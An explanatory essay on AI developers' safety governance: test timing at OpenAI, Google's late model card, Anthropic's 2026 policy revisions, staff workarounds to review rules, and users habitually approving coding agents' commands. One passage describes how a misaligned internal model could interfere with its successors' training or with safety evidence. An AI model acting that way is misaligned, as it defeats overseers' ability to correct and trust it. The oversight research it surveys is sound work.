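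A spokeswoman replied that the launch had been stressful but that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process". A member of the team responsible for the tests said staff had completed all of them on a compressed schedule. The team member added that this was not the best way to do it and that the company was rethinking its approach.

If that account is right, OpenAI followed its process as written, but it did more than that only if a bad result could have delayed the launch. The party suggests that leaders didn't expect a bad result, though they could still have cancelled it. OpenAI also held back the model's new voice feature until the autumn for further safety tests, so testing could evidently delay at least part of the product. A record made before the tests, listing which results would postpone the launch, would be better evidence. It would also help to know how many days remained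 between the last test and the launch. If repairing a failure takes two weeks and the tests end the night before the launch, they can do little more than provide material for the report.

OpenAI's May 2026 framework now requires the company to record its reasoning about a model's remaining risk. An investigator could check the date of that record to see whether the reasoning came before or after the commitment to launch. Outsiders still can't learn from any of this how many days testers now get.

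The same comparison of dates works for any document that a team may have written after the decision. An auditor should compare the document's date with when the decision became hard to reverse. This is often before the signature, because the company may already have booked advertising or promised customers a launch date. If the access history shows that only its author opened a risk assessment before the launch, the assessment played no direct part in the decision. A file written to justify a settled decision rarely contains a serious argument against it. A late document can still be honest, though. A team may finish writing a model card after the launch using results that the decision-maker already had, so an auditor should date the results as well as the text.

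### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but published no model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) says this appeared to break several promises. Google had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had also promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limits and risk assessments.

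Google DeepMind replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no card. Google DeepMind also didn't say in its reply whether the British or American government's AI institutes had tested the model, although Google had earlier promised to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing risks.

Google's other defence came from its head of product for Gemini, who told TechCrunch that the March version was an experimental release and that Google would publish a card once the model was generally available. By that definition, no report was due yet. Critics thought the duty began on the day the public could use the model.

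The critics had the better argument. The pledge covered major public releases, and members of the public were using the model. They needed to know its limits whether or not Google called it an experiment. Google could fairly say that trial releases help to find problems, and that requiring a full report for each would discourage them. But a company that wants an exemption for trials should tie it to facts that outsiders can check, such as a cap on the number of users or an end date, so that it can't delay the report on any launch by calling it an experiment.

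Google published a short card in mid-April, before the model became generally available in June, and some researchers complained that it lacked detail. Other companies had similar lapses that year. Nolan and Kahn note that OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after release, and that critics found Meta's safety report on Llama 4 too short. Under California's SB 53, a company in Google's position would now have to argue over the legal meaning of "deploy", and could face a penalty if it lost.

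### Models that only employees use

The White House pledge had a larger gap, because it applied only to public releases. A model that only employees use may write the company's code and run its experiments. Anthropic's policy describes how such a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A rule that applies only from public release can therefore miss the period when a misbehaving model could do some of the most lasting damage.

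Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) only partly covers internal use. Under the policy, the company publishes a risk report on all its public models every three to six months. The report includes an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. At a minimum, this covers any model that the company uses for large-scale research without human involvement. If Anthropic makes that determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

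The 30 days run from when Anthropic decides that a model qualifies, not from the model's first use. Suppose employees start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic takes six weeks to decide that it qualifies. Anthropic could publish its analysis on 12 May, after more than ten weeks of use, and meet the deadline. If it never decided that the model qualified, no deadline would apply.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, is more specific and counts only internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated AI research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. An internal model that was unusually dangerous only because of its knowledge of biological weapons would not have to be included. This makes some sense, because a company has fewer employees than customers and knows them better. But a dishonest employee, or a thief who stole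 the model, could still misuse it.

Coverage has improved since 2023, and Google's framework and California's law now both cover some internal use. To find the remaining gaps at a particular company, an auditor can use the access logs to list the models staff are using, then write beside each model the rules that apply to it. The auditor should start with the most capable model that has no rules beside it. The same method works for features, users and types of attack.

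### How Anthropic's policy changed in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework. Its central promise was that if a model reached a certain level of danger, the company would need stronger safeguards before going further. In the 2024 version, Anthropic restated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

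Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the main terms.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Changes by version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
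| If safeguards for a dangerous model are inadequate | Pause | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can make a strong case for safety | Adds that Anthropic may also pause in other situations |
| Goals for better safeguards | Required safeguards for each level of danger, largely undefined for the highest levels | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" | Same |
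| Outside review of risk reports | No regular risk reports | Required if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information | An independent trust can also request a review, and must approve the reviewers |
| Who sees the full report inside the company | No regular risk reports | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |

The conditions for a delay don't cover the case where a competitor is close behind and less careful, which may be the most likely one. In that case, Anthropic could go ahead with a dangerous model after assessing the risk and explaining why the benefits justify the risk. If the comparison with competitors played a major part in the decision, the company's board and the trust would both have to approve.

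Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a separate post. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing didn't establish that the risk was high. Stronger models had arrived by the time longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly. And one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards at the higher levels. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers was not yet possible. An executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

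A rule change deserves suspicion when it comes just as the rule starts to bind, as this one may have. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old threshold for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. The old rule might therefore soon have become burdensome to follow.

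An earlier example came in May 2025, the month Anthropic first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. On 14 May it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger was misuse by large numbers of users, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. The argument may be right, but Anthropic had revised the same policy six weeks earlier without making this change.

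Timing alone can't show that compliance exists only on paper, because companies also learn most about a rule when they are about to apply it. But if every late revision loosens a rule, learning is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's revisions since February have tightened some rules and loosened others. The trust has gained powers over outside review, and the company must now disclose each redaction in a public report. However, fewer employees are entitled to see the full version, a change Anthropic attributed to its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

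In July, Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for automated research. The threshold would no longer be crossed if AI greatly sped up progress compared with having no AI tools, but other slowdowns kept the overall pace constant. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, so the new wording did not keep the rule from applying for long, although it looks like a definition that excludes an awkward case.

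### When an open revision is better than an ignored rule

A company that can't meet a rule can define its terms loosely instead of revising it openly. Anthropic pointed out that it could have defined its higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. If it had done this, an auditor comparing its conduct with its documents would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic instead revised the policy openly, which brought a wave of criticism because readers could see what had changed.

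Rules that nobody follows also do harm. Staff who see their managers ignore one rule learn that the others may be optional too. Regulators and customers may rely on a protection that doesn't exist. A company may be safer if it replaces such a rule with a weaker one that it follows. Even if it isn't, outsiders will know what standard the company really applies and can argue against it.

This argument only partly fits Anthropic's revision. Anthropic had acted on the old promise by putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a pause by Anthropic alone would make the world less safe, had not yet arisen. The promise was also possible to keep. Perfect protection against state attackers may be out of reach, but the old rule required Anthropic to stop if safeguards were missing, which a company can always do.

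The dispute is about whether stopping would help. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. That could well be true, but it depends on how competitors would behave, and a company that profits from continuing is badly placed to judge that alone. Approval by the board and the trust gives some protection against this bias, though both are part of Anthropic's own structure.

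Critics also object that people relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks how far Anthropic broke its word and how far it had benefited from others believing it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the policy was always open to revision, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

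If employees did say this, they overpromised, because the document's own text allowed for revision. Anthropic made the February change openly and did not breach the pause rule, because it published the new rule before going ahead with a model that it judged the old rule would have stopped. But outsiders now have reason to discount Anthropic's other promises, including those in the new version. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds when pausing is difficult, and competition was a foreseeable difficulty in 2023.

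Anthropic's later conduct is mixed evidence on whether it needs a binding rule. It didn't present November's training delay as required by the policy, which suggests that a company can accept some delay without one. But Anthropic could also have decided against the delay, and nobody could have accused it of breaking a commitment.

To its credit, Anthropic published the new text by the day it took effect, gave detailed reasons, and kept the old versions online. But other choices made the change harder to follow. Its web page has a marked-up comparison for each small update from 3.1 to 3.3 but lists none for version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite. The policy's changelog refers readers to the separate post instead of listing the differences. Anthropic has also promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could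 confirm that every risk report came out on time without asking whether any report had changed a decision.

A company that revises a safety rule could let outsiders judge the effect by continuing to apply the old rule on paper for a year. It would record what the old rule would have required for each new model and publish the cases where the new rule required something different. If the old rule would have delayed none of six models, the revision made little practical difference that year. If it would have stopped four, readers could compare those launches with the company's stated reasons for changing the rule.

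## Finding workarounds and their causes

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in public, outsiders could compare the versions and object. Staff who find an internal rule unworkable usually change what they do without changing the document, so an investigator has to know what these workarounds look like and why people use them.

The table sorts workarounds by what people do. It includes extra precautions as well as shortcuts, since both depart from the prescribed process.

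| What staff do | Example from AI development | Real or invented |
|---|---|---|
| Skip a step | A data scientist leaves out the fairness and validation sections of a design template | Real |
| Split a change | Prompt edits of more than 50 lines need review, so a team submits a 60-line edit in two parts | Invented |
| Declare the work out of scope | A data scientist answers at once that a project raises no responsible-AI concerns | Real |
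| Use an unapproved tool | An engineer pastes unreleased training code into a personal chatbot account | Invented |
| Approve without reading | Developers click "yes" whenever a coding agent asks to run a command | Real |
| Add an informal safeguard | A product manager checks a model's answers for obvious mistakes, though no rule requires it | Real |

The same workaround can have different causes. Someone might skip the fairness section because of a deadline, because the questions make no sense, or because fairness seems irrelevant to the product. A company that guesses the cause wrong may send people on a training course when they needed more time.

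### The compliance budget

Security researchers have studied why conscientious people ignore rules. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended largely on the burdens and benefits they expected. People will put only limited effort into security, and each new demand uses up some of it. Beautement and colleagues argue that compliance falls beyond that limit, so a company should reserve that effort for the rules that matter most.

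Suppose an engineer will put up with three hours of compliance work a week, and existing forms and training take two and a half. A new one-hour record of model tests brings the total to three and a half. The engineer now has to drop something, and may well choose a task nobody will notice is missing, perhaps a careful rerun of the red-team tests, and keep filling in the form that sends automatic reminders. Each department can think its own rule is reasonable because no department sees the total.

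The budget is easy to misuse as an explanation, because after any lapse anyone can say it had run out. Seventeen interviews can show how employees describe their choices, but they can't establish that employees have a fixed limit. A company could test the idea by dropping a useless form and checking whether staff then follow unrelated rules more carefully. If they do, the rules were probably competing for the same effort. If nothing changes, the company should look for another cause.

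### Staff who make their own protections

People who break a security rule may still be trying to protect the company. In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All of them understood that their information was sensitive, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. But 47 described security rules that slowed their main work. One copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, admitting that this wasn't perfect but was quicker than following the policy.

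Slow support also led to workarounds. Thirty-eight employees had found their own solutions because the IT department took too long, and 13 described people using colleagues' accounts. One new team member used other people's logins for about four months and got his own access only when he was about to leave. If an AI company's testers did the same, their activity would be logged under the wrong names, and an auditor who relied on those logs would be misled even though nobody intended it.

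Kirlappos and colleagues use "shadow security" for the protections that staff devise when they think they can't follow the official ones. These protections can be weaker than staff believe. One employee deleted a copy of a file from a memory stick, but deleted files can often be recovered. The protections can also be tiring. One employee carried two laptops because neither allowed all the necessary work, and this took effort that could have gone into following other rules.

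Managers often knew about the workarounds. Fifty-seven employees said they learned about security through their manager or colleagues, yet the three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight employees said the company had ignored problems they reported. All the participants had volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. The study also counted how many people mentioned a problem, not how often it happened. Still, *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also points to conflict between security and productive work.

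### How researchers traced workarounds in hospitals

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) provides the most detailed model for investigating workarounds. The researchers studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. Before giving a drug, nurses were supposed to scan one bar code on the package and another on the patient's wristband. A computer then warned them if the patient, drug, dose or time didn't match the order. The researchers combined five methods to find out how and why nurses were bypassing the scans.

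| Method | In the hospitals | A version for AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the work | 62 structured observations, plus shadowing of 31 nurses | Sit with an engineer who is preparing a release |
| Interviews | 29 nurses, plus pharmacists and managers | Talk to engineers, testers and reviewers separately |
| Meetings | Staff discussions of the system's problems | Attend launch meetings and reviews of incidents |
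| Failure analysis | A list of 202 ways the process could fail, 92 of them involving the bar-code system | List how each review step could fail, and why |
| Logs | 307,698 records of drugs given, from one month at four hospitals | Compare deployments, test runs and approvals |

The researchers checked each suspected workaround against hospital policy and identified 15 types. Seven left out a step, such as scanning the patient. Another type put steps in the wrong order, with nurses recording a drug as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven changed a step or added one. For example, some nurses stuck copies of patients' bar codes on door frames or wore them on belt rings, so that they could scan the codes without going to the bed.

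Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded and for 4.2% of patients. A nurse with an urgent dose and a torn label may have no other choice, so an override isn't always a workaround. In more than three quarters of the drug overrides (24,620 of 31,772), nurses logged only that something wouldn't scan, but not why. Observers could see the reasons, which included smudged labels, dying batteries, and bar codes covered by a sticker reminding staff to scan them. The copies on the door frames didn't show up in the log, because scanning one produced a normal record.

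Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 causes in the technology, the tasks, the organisation, the patients and the surroundings, and most workarounds had more than one cause. The researchers linked giving a drug without scanning it to 19 causes, and slow or awkward scanning to 14 of the 15 workarounds. Staff sometimes made a cause worse by working around it. After a few batteries failed, staff kept the machines constantly on charge, which made the batteries fail sooner, and one group of hospitals eventually replaced them all.

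None of the workarounds was malicious, and the scans did some good. In one later year, warnings at four of the hospitals apparently led staff to correct a drug or patient 23,828 times. The researchers didn't count the errors that workarounds caused, so the most common workaround may not be the most dangerous. The nurses also knew that someone was watching, so they probably followed the rules more closely than usual. Nurses still work around newer systems. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, a more recent study, they left the computer in the corridor and memorised patients' details.

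An AI developer can use all five methods, and its logs may be better than a hospital's, because most code changes and test runs leave a record. Observing the work is harder. A nurse gives drugs many times in a shift, so an observer soon sees dozens of complete cases, but work on a model release can take months and take place in private messages and on many people's screens. The hospitals also had a clear standard, which was that the right drug went to the right patient. No scan can show that a model is safe, so AI staff have more room to argue that a step was unnecessary. Engineers can also automate a workaround, and a script that fills in a review form can spread through a company in a day, whereas a nurse has to make each copy of a wristband.

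### Staff who think review doesn't apply to them

People also avoid review for reasons other than effort. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI is short for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation in 2023. The organisation wanted to strengthen its review process and already had templates, training and a team that coached data scientists through the steps. The data scientists mostly ignored the process. One skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part on data sources, which helped with her immediate task. One team filled in its assessments afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied.

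When Nahar and colleagues asked another data scientist about possible concerns, the immediate answer was "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect that news coverage had led staff to think of AI harm as racial or gender bias. A team whose product involved neither race nor gender could then overlook privacy, safety and unfairness to other groups. If so, shortening the form would help only a little, because staff who see no risk would still consider it a waste of time.

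The researchers tested a different remedy on 29 practitioners, using a language model to write surprising stories about harm from each participant's own product. In one sample story, maintenance software neglects a rarely used lift until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it. People who read such stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as people who read ordinary stories, and they found more kinds of harm. This supports the idea that perceived relevance matters. But it was a single research session, and participants might treat a real form as they did before once a deadline approached.

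The observations come from one organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they weren't allowed to record. Some of the templates seem to have been optional, since one developer said she would use them only if the organisation required it. Ignoring an optional template doesn't break a rule, so an investigator should find out what was compulsory before counting workarounds.

### Informal checks that become official

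Some staff do more than the rules require. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs in several countries. About 80% of respondents reported at least one responsible-AI practice. The most common was protecting private data, at 47%, while only 14% tested a system by attacking it. In the interviews, product managers described doing quick "gutchecks" of a model's output and keeping private data out of other companies' models. These practices needed few resources, rarely delayed a product and didn't need a senior manager's support.

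Some organisations later made such practices official by adopting evaluation tools or structured reviews. One manager described a tool in which staff recorded how they had collected each dataset and under what licence. Each approved dataset got a number that went into the product's record, so security or compliance staff could look it up later. Other people can inspect a record like this, and it lasts longer than an informal check, which depends on the person who thought of it and may disappear when that person changes jobs.

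Informal checks also leave gaps. More than three quarters of respondents said it was unclear what "responsibility" meant in practice. One interviewee, speaking about the many teams that handled a product before launch, said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". An investigator can ask each team which checks it believes other teams carry out, then ask those teams whether they do.

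The more expensive checks probably need official backing. Smith and colleagues found that, after allowing for company size and industry, respondents whose organisations had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial tests. This doesn't mean they were 14 times as likely to do them. If 5% of people without a policy ran such tests, 14 times the odds would correspond to about 43% of people with one. The policy may not have caused the difference, since a company that already tests its products is probably more inclined to write one.

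### Unapproved AI tools

The best figures on unapproved AI tools cover employees in general, not those at AI developers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. More of them used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%). Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy, and 61% had avoided revealing their AI use.

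Many people may not know the policy. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organisation, 41 of 65 respondents knew of no AI policy, another 18 were unclear about the details, and only six said they knew the policy and followed it. These answers aren't evidence of violations, because the study doesn't establish that a policy existed. Participants also asked for AI tools suitable for sensitive information, so an investigator can usefully ask what staff can do with any unapproved tool that they can't do with the approved one.

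Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. But a ban alone may make people more secretive, and most respondents in the 2025 survey were already hiding some of their AI use. A company would then see fewer reports and might conclude that the problem had gone away.

### Approving by habit

Coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands, often stop to ask for permission. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve without checking. In a more direct test, a research firm paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous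 command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually recognisable.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fall fits the compliance budget, since each request uses up some attention. But about five in six testers missed the danger even near the start, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures. Perhaps the testers cared less about a test project than they would about their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default.

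Some approval requests are hard to judge even when the user is paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. The user's approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run an installation script, for instance, looks routine even if the script contains something destructive.

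Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% to 43%). Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, too small a difference to rule out chance.

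The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others for six of the seven types of action. These self-reports can't show what a good warning would achieve, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on a warning alone. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were more careful with four of the riskier types of action, perhaps because they had something specific to check.

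If software stops asking for approval because a user has repeatedly granted it, a habit can become a standing permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn designers against treating repeated approval as the user's settled wish, because it may only reflect fatigue.

Habits may also develop over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed AI-written changes to open-source software. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half, while their comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

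Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because approvals rose most among reviewers whose comments fell. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and they had no direct measure of code quality. A company could settle the question for its own reviewers by having a second person examine a random sample of old and recent approved changes. If the reviewers have become careless, that person should find more missed flaws in the recent changes than in old ones of similar difficulty.

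### How to look

Logs are a good place to start, because they cover everyone and don't rely on staff admitting to workarounds. Comparing deployments with approvals shows which releases skipped review or were approved late. Some of these may be emergency repairs that the rules allow, so the investigator should ask before counting them as workarounds.

A cluster of changes just below a review threshold can reveal that staff are splitting larger changes to avoid review. For example, if a company starts to require review for prompt edits of more than 50 lines, many edits might then fall just under 50 lines.

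| Lines changed | Edits in the six months before the rule | Edits in the six months after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 140 | 161 |
| 21–40 | 66 | 65 |
| 41–50 | 30 | 51 |
| 51–60 | 27 | 7 |
| More than 60 | 45 | 44 |

The number of edits just above the threshold fell from 27 to seven, while the number just below it rose by 21 and the number of the smallest edits also rose by 21. Teams that cut a 55-line edit into pieces of 45 and ten lines would produce this pattern. Chance could easily explain the rise among the smallest edits, but probably not the fall just above the threshold. The investigator should look for pairs of edits that the same team made to the same prompt within a few days. If there are none, the teams may simply have written shorter edits, which the company might welcome.

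Finding reviewers who approve by habit requires different methods. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals by one reviewer so that someone else can check them. A company can also copy Anthropic's experiment by placing a known flaw in a harmless practice file and counting how many reviewers find it. It should tell staff about such tests in advance and publish results for the whole group instead of individuals.

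None of this would catch a workaround that leaves a correct-looking record, like the bar code on a door frame. To find those, an investigator has to watch people work. The investigator can follow one change from the first idea to the release and sit beside the engineer who fills in the form. It helps to notice where the engineer gets the answers, because no log will show that they were copied from last month's file or that a colleague explained which box avoids a review.

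People will say a good deal about their workarounds if they don't expect punishment. In the shadow security study, the company's head of information security promised that nobody would identify the participants or follow up what they said. The interviewers asked about employees' experience with the rules and didn't press for violations. One employee volunteered "the first trick that was taught to me", which was to have senders change a file's extension to get it past a filter. An investigator at an AI company could ask what a new colleague needs to know to get a release through on time. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question, and raising it in the same interview will make people say less.

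Even an anonymous survey may miss people who are afraid to answer honestly. A method called randomised response gives them more protection. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the total still gives an estimate:

share who used the workaround = 2 × share who answered "yes" − 1

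If 130 of 200 staff (65%) answer "yes", the estimate is 30%. The coin tosses add a lot of noise, so the true figure could plausibly be from 17% to 43%. The method is better for learning whether a workaround is rare or common than for detecting a small change.

The investigator can then compare the possible causes with the evidence.

| Possible cause | What the investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|
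| Staff don't know the rule | They can't describe it, even in a relaxed conversation |
| Following it takes too much effort | Workarounds increase when deadlines or other demands pile up |
| Following it is impossible | Careful staff depart from it as often as careless ones |
| Staff think it doesn't apply | They answer "not applicable" within seconds, even on a short form |
| The request tells them too little | They can't explain what they have just approved |
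| Approval has become a habit | They catch fewer planted flaws after a long run of safe requests |

Several of these causes may be present at once, as they were in the hospitals. The surest test is to remove one and count the workarounds again. If a company halves the length of its form and staff write "not applicable" just as quickly, the length probably wasn't the main problem.

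## Judging whether a workaround shows a design flaw or a breach

Once an investigator has found a workaround and its likely cause, a manager has to decide whether to change the rule, discipline someone, or both. People who study accidents and misconduct disagree about where to start. Some treat a common workaround as evidence against the rule, while others expect teams to evade even a good rule when they are under pressure to launch.

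### The case for blaming the rule

When many conscientious people depart from the same rule, the rule is more likely to be at fault than all of them are. They know about conditions that its writers didn't foresee, as the nurses with torn labels did. Trade unions have long relied on the fact that normal work depends on sensible departures from the rules. In a "work to rule", staff follow every instruction to the letter, and output falls. And if people can put only limited effort into compliance, someone who skips one step may be saving that effort for a more important one.

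When a rule doesn't fit the work, punishing people for bypassing it hides the evidence of the problem. Suppose 200 releases a year skip a review step and one of them leaks customers' data. The company dismisses the engineer behind that release. The engineers behind the other 199 also skipped the step but were luckier, and they now have a reason to fill in the missing forms afterwards. The next year, the log shows 20 bypasses. Managers conclude that discipline worked, but nobody can tell whether staff skip the step less often or hide it better, and the rule is still in force.

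This argument is right about punishment, but a rule that many people break isn't always badly designed. People may break a rule that fits the work well because they dislike being slowed down. Many drivers break speed limits, for example, but few do so because the limit makes driving impossible.

### The case for blaming incentives

A product team gets the credit for an early launch, while users and the public bear much of the harm if the product goes wrong. A better review process can't fully remove the team's motive to avoid review. Even if the wait is only an hour, a team that expects the reviewer to refuse still has a reason not to ask.

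Teams can also hear an objection and go ahead. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about putting its early model into Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, because of "inaccurate or bizarre" replies. Microsoft launched it anyway. If the report is right, the problem wasn't that Microsoft lacked a usable way to learn about the risk.

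People may evade a rule without feeling that they are doing so. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how this can happen in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and under the original design hot gas should never have damaged them. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and decided the remaining safety margin was large enough, and the shuttle flew again. They found more damage after later flights and judged it acceptable, partly because earlier flights had survived similar damage.

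Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which a group accepts a departure from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the standard. On the eve of Challenger's last launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against flying because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's managers then reversed the advice.

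Shuttles had flown safely 24 times, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights would still have been about 38% (0.96^24). Similarly, an AI team that has skipped a review 24 times without visible harm has little evidence that skipping it carries no rare danger.

Vaughan's book only partly supports the view that incentives are to blame. She rejected the explanation that NASA's managers knowingly broke rules to stay on schedule. They had largely followed their procedures, including the formal procedures for accepting a known risk. Schedule pressure did harm by changing what they considered acceptable. If she is right, pressure can weaken a good standard, but threatening to punish individuals would have had little effect because they didn't think they were doing anything wrong.

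Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, described a related process in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. Written orders required fighters to sweep the area before any other aircraft entered it, but helicopter crews had long been entering before the sweep. They were also transmitting the wrong identification code for that area. These habits had caused no trouble on ordinary days. That morning the fighter pilots assumed no friendly aircraft could be there ahead of them.

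Practical drift is Snook's term for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. It becomes dangerous when one group relies on a rule that another group has stopped following. At an AI developer, a product team might stop rerunning its tests after small prompt changes because the safety team's filter catches most bad answers. Meanwhile, the safety team might loosen the filter, believing the product team still runs the tests. Each decision looks reasonable to the people making it, but the company loses both protections.

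Drift often begins with a rule that doesn't quite fit, so people who blame the rule also have reason to be careful. Even if a workaround started as a sensible response to a bad rule, the company can't let it continue unaddressed while working out a better rule, because other people may be relying on the old one.

### Questions to ask about a single departure

Suppose an engineer notices on a Friday evening that the document assistant is putting one customer's address into other customers' letters. She immediately rewrites the assistant's instructions without the required review. An investigator can ask seven questions about this, following the order of the table.

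| Question | Evidence to look for | The engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Did she know the rule? | Her own description of it, as well as the training record | Yes, she had followed it many times |
| Could she have followed it? | Reviewers' hours, and the access and tools she had | Not before Monday, when a reviewer was next at work |
| Would a competent colleague have done the same? | Answers from engineers who don't know how the story ended | Four out of five would have |
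| Was an approved alternative open? | Emergency procedures, and whether staff knew of them | She could have switched the feature off, but nobody had told her so |
| Did she disclose it? | Messages and the change log | She wrote to the reviewers that night |
| Who gained? | Launch dates, targets and bonuses | Mainly the customers |
| Who bore the risk? | Who used the product, and what they knew | Customers, if her new instructions were faulty |

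These answers suggest that the rule needs an emergency provision and that the engineer deserves thanks. If a reviewer had been on duty, the problem had been only an ugly layout, and the engineer had logged the change as a spelling correction to protect a Monday launch, that would have been a breach, even if the new instructions worked perfectly.

Asking the questions in this order keeps the investigator from judging the case by its outcome. People who know that a choice ended badly tend to judge it more harshly than they would have at the time. The first two questions can also rule out a breach, since nobody can breach a rule they didn't know or couldn't follow. In that case the investigator should look at whoever failed to explain the rule or provide the means to follow it.

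The third question is the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason popularised in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), crediting the idea to Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines replacing the person with someone of similar training and experience who knew only what the person knew at the time. If the substitute would probably have acted the same way, blaming the individual achieves little, because the next person in the job will do the same. Reason suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would have behaved differently.

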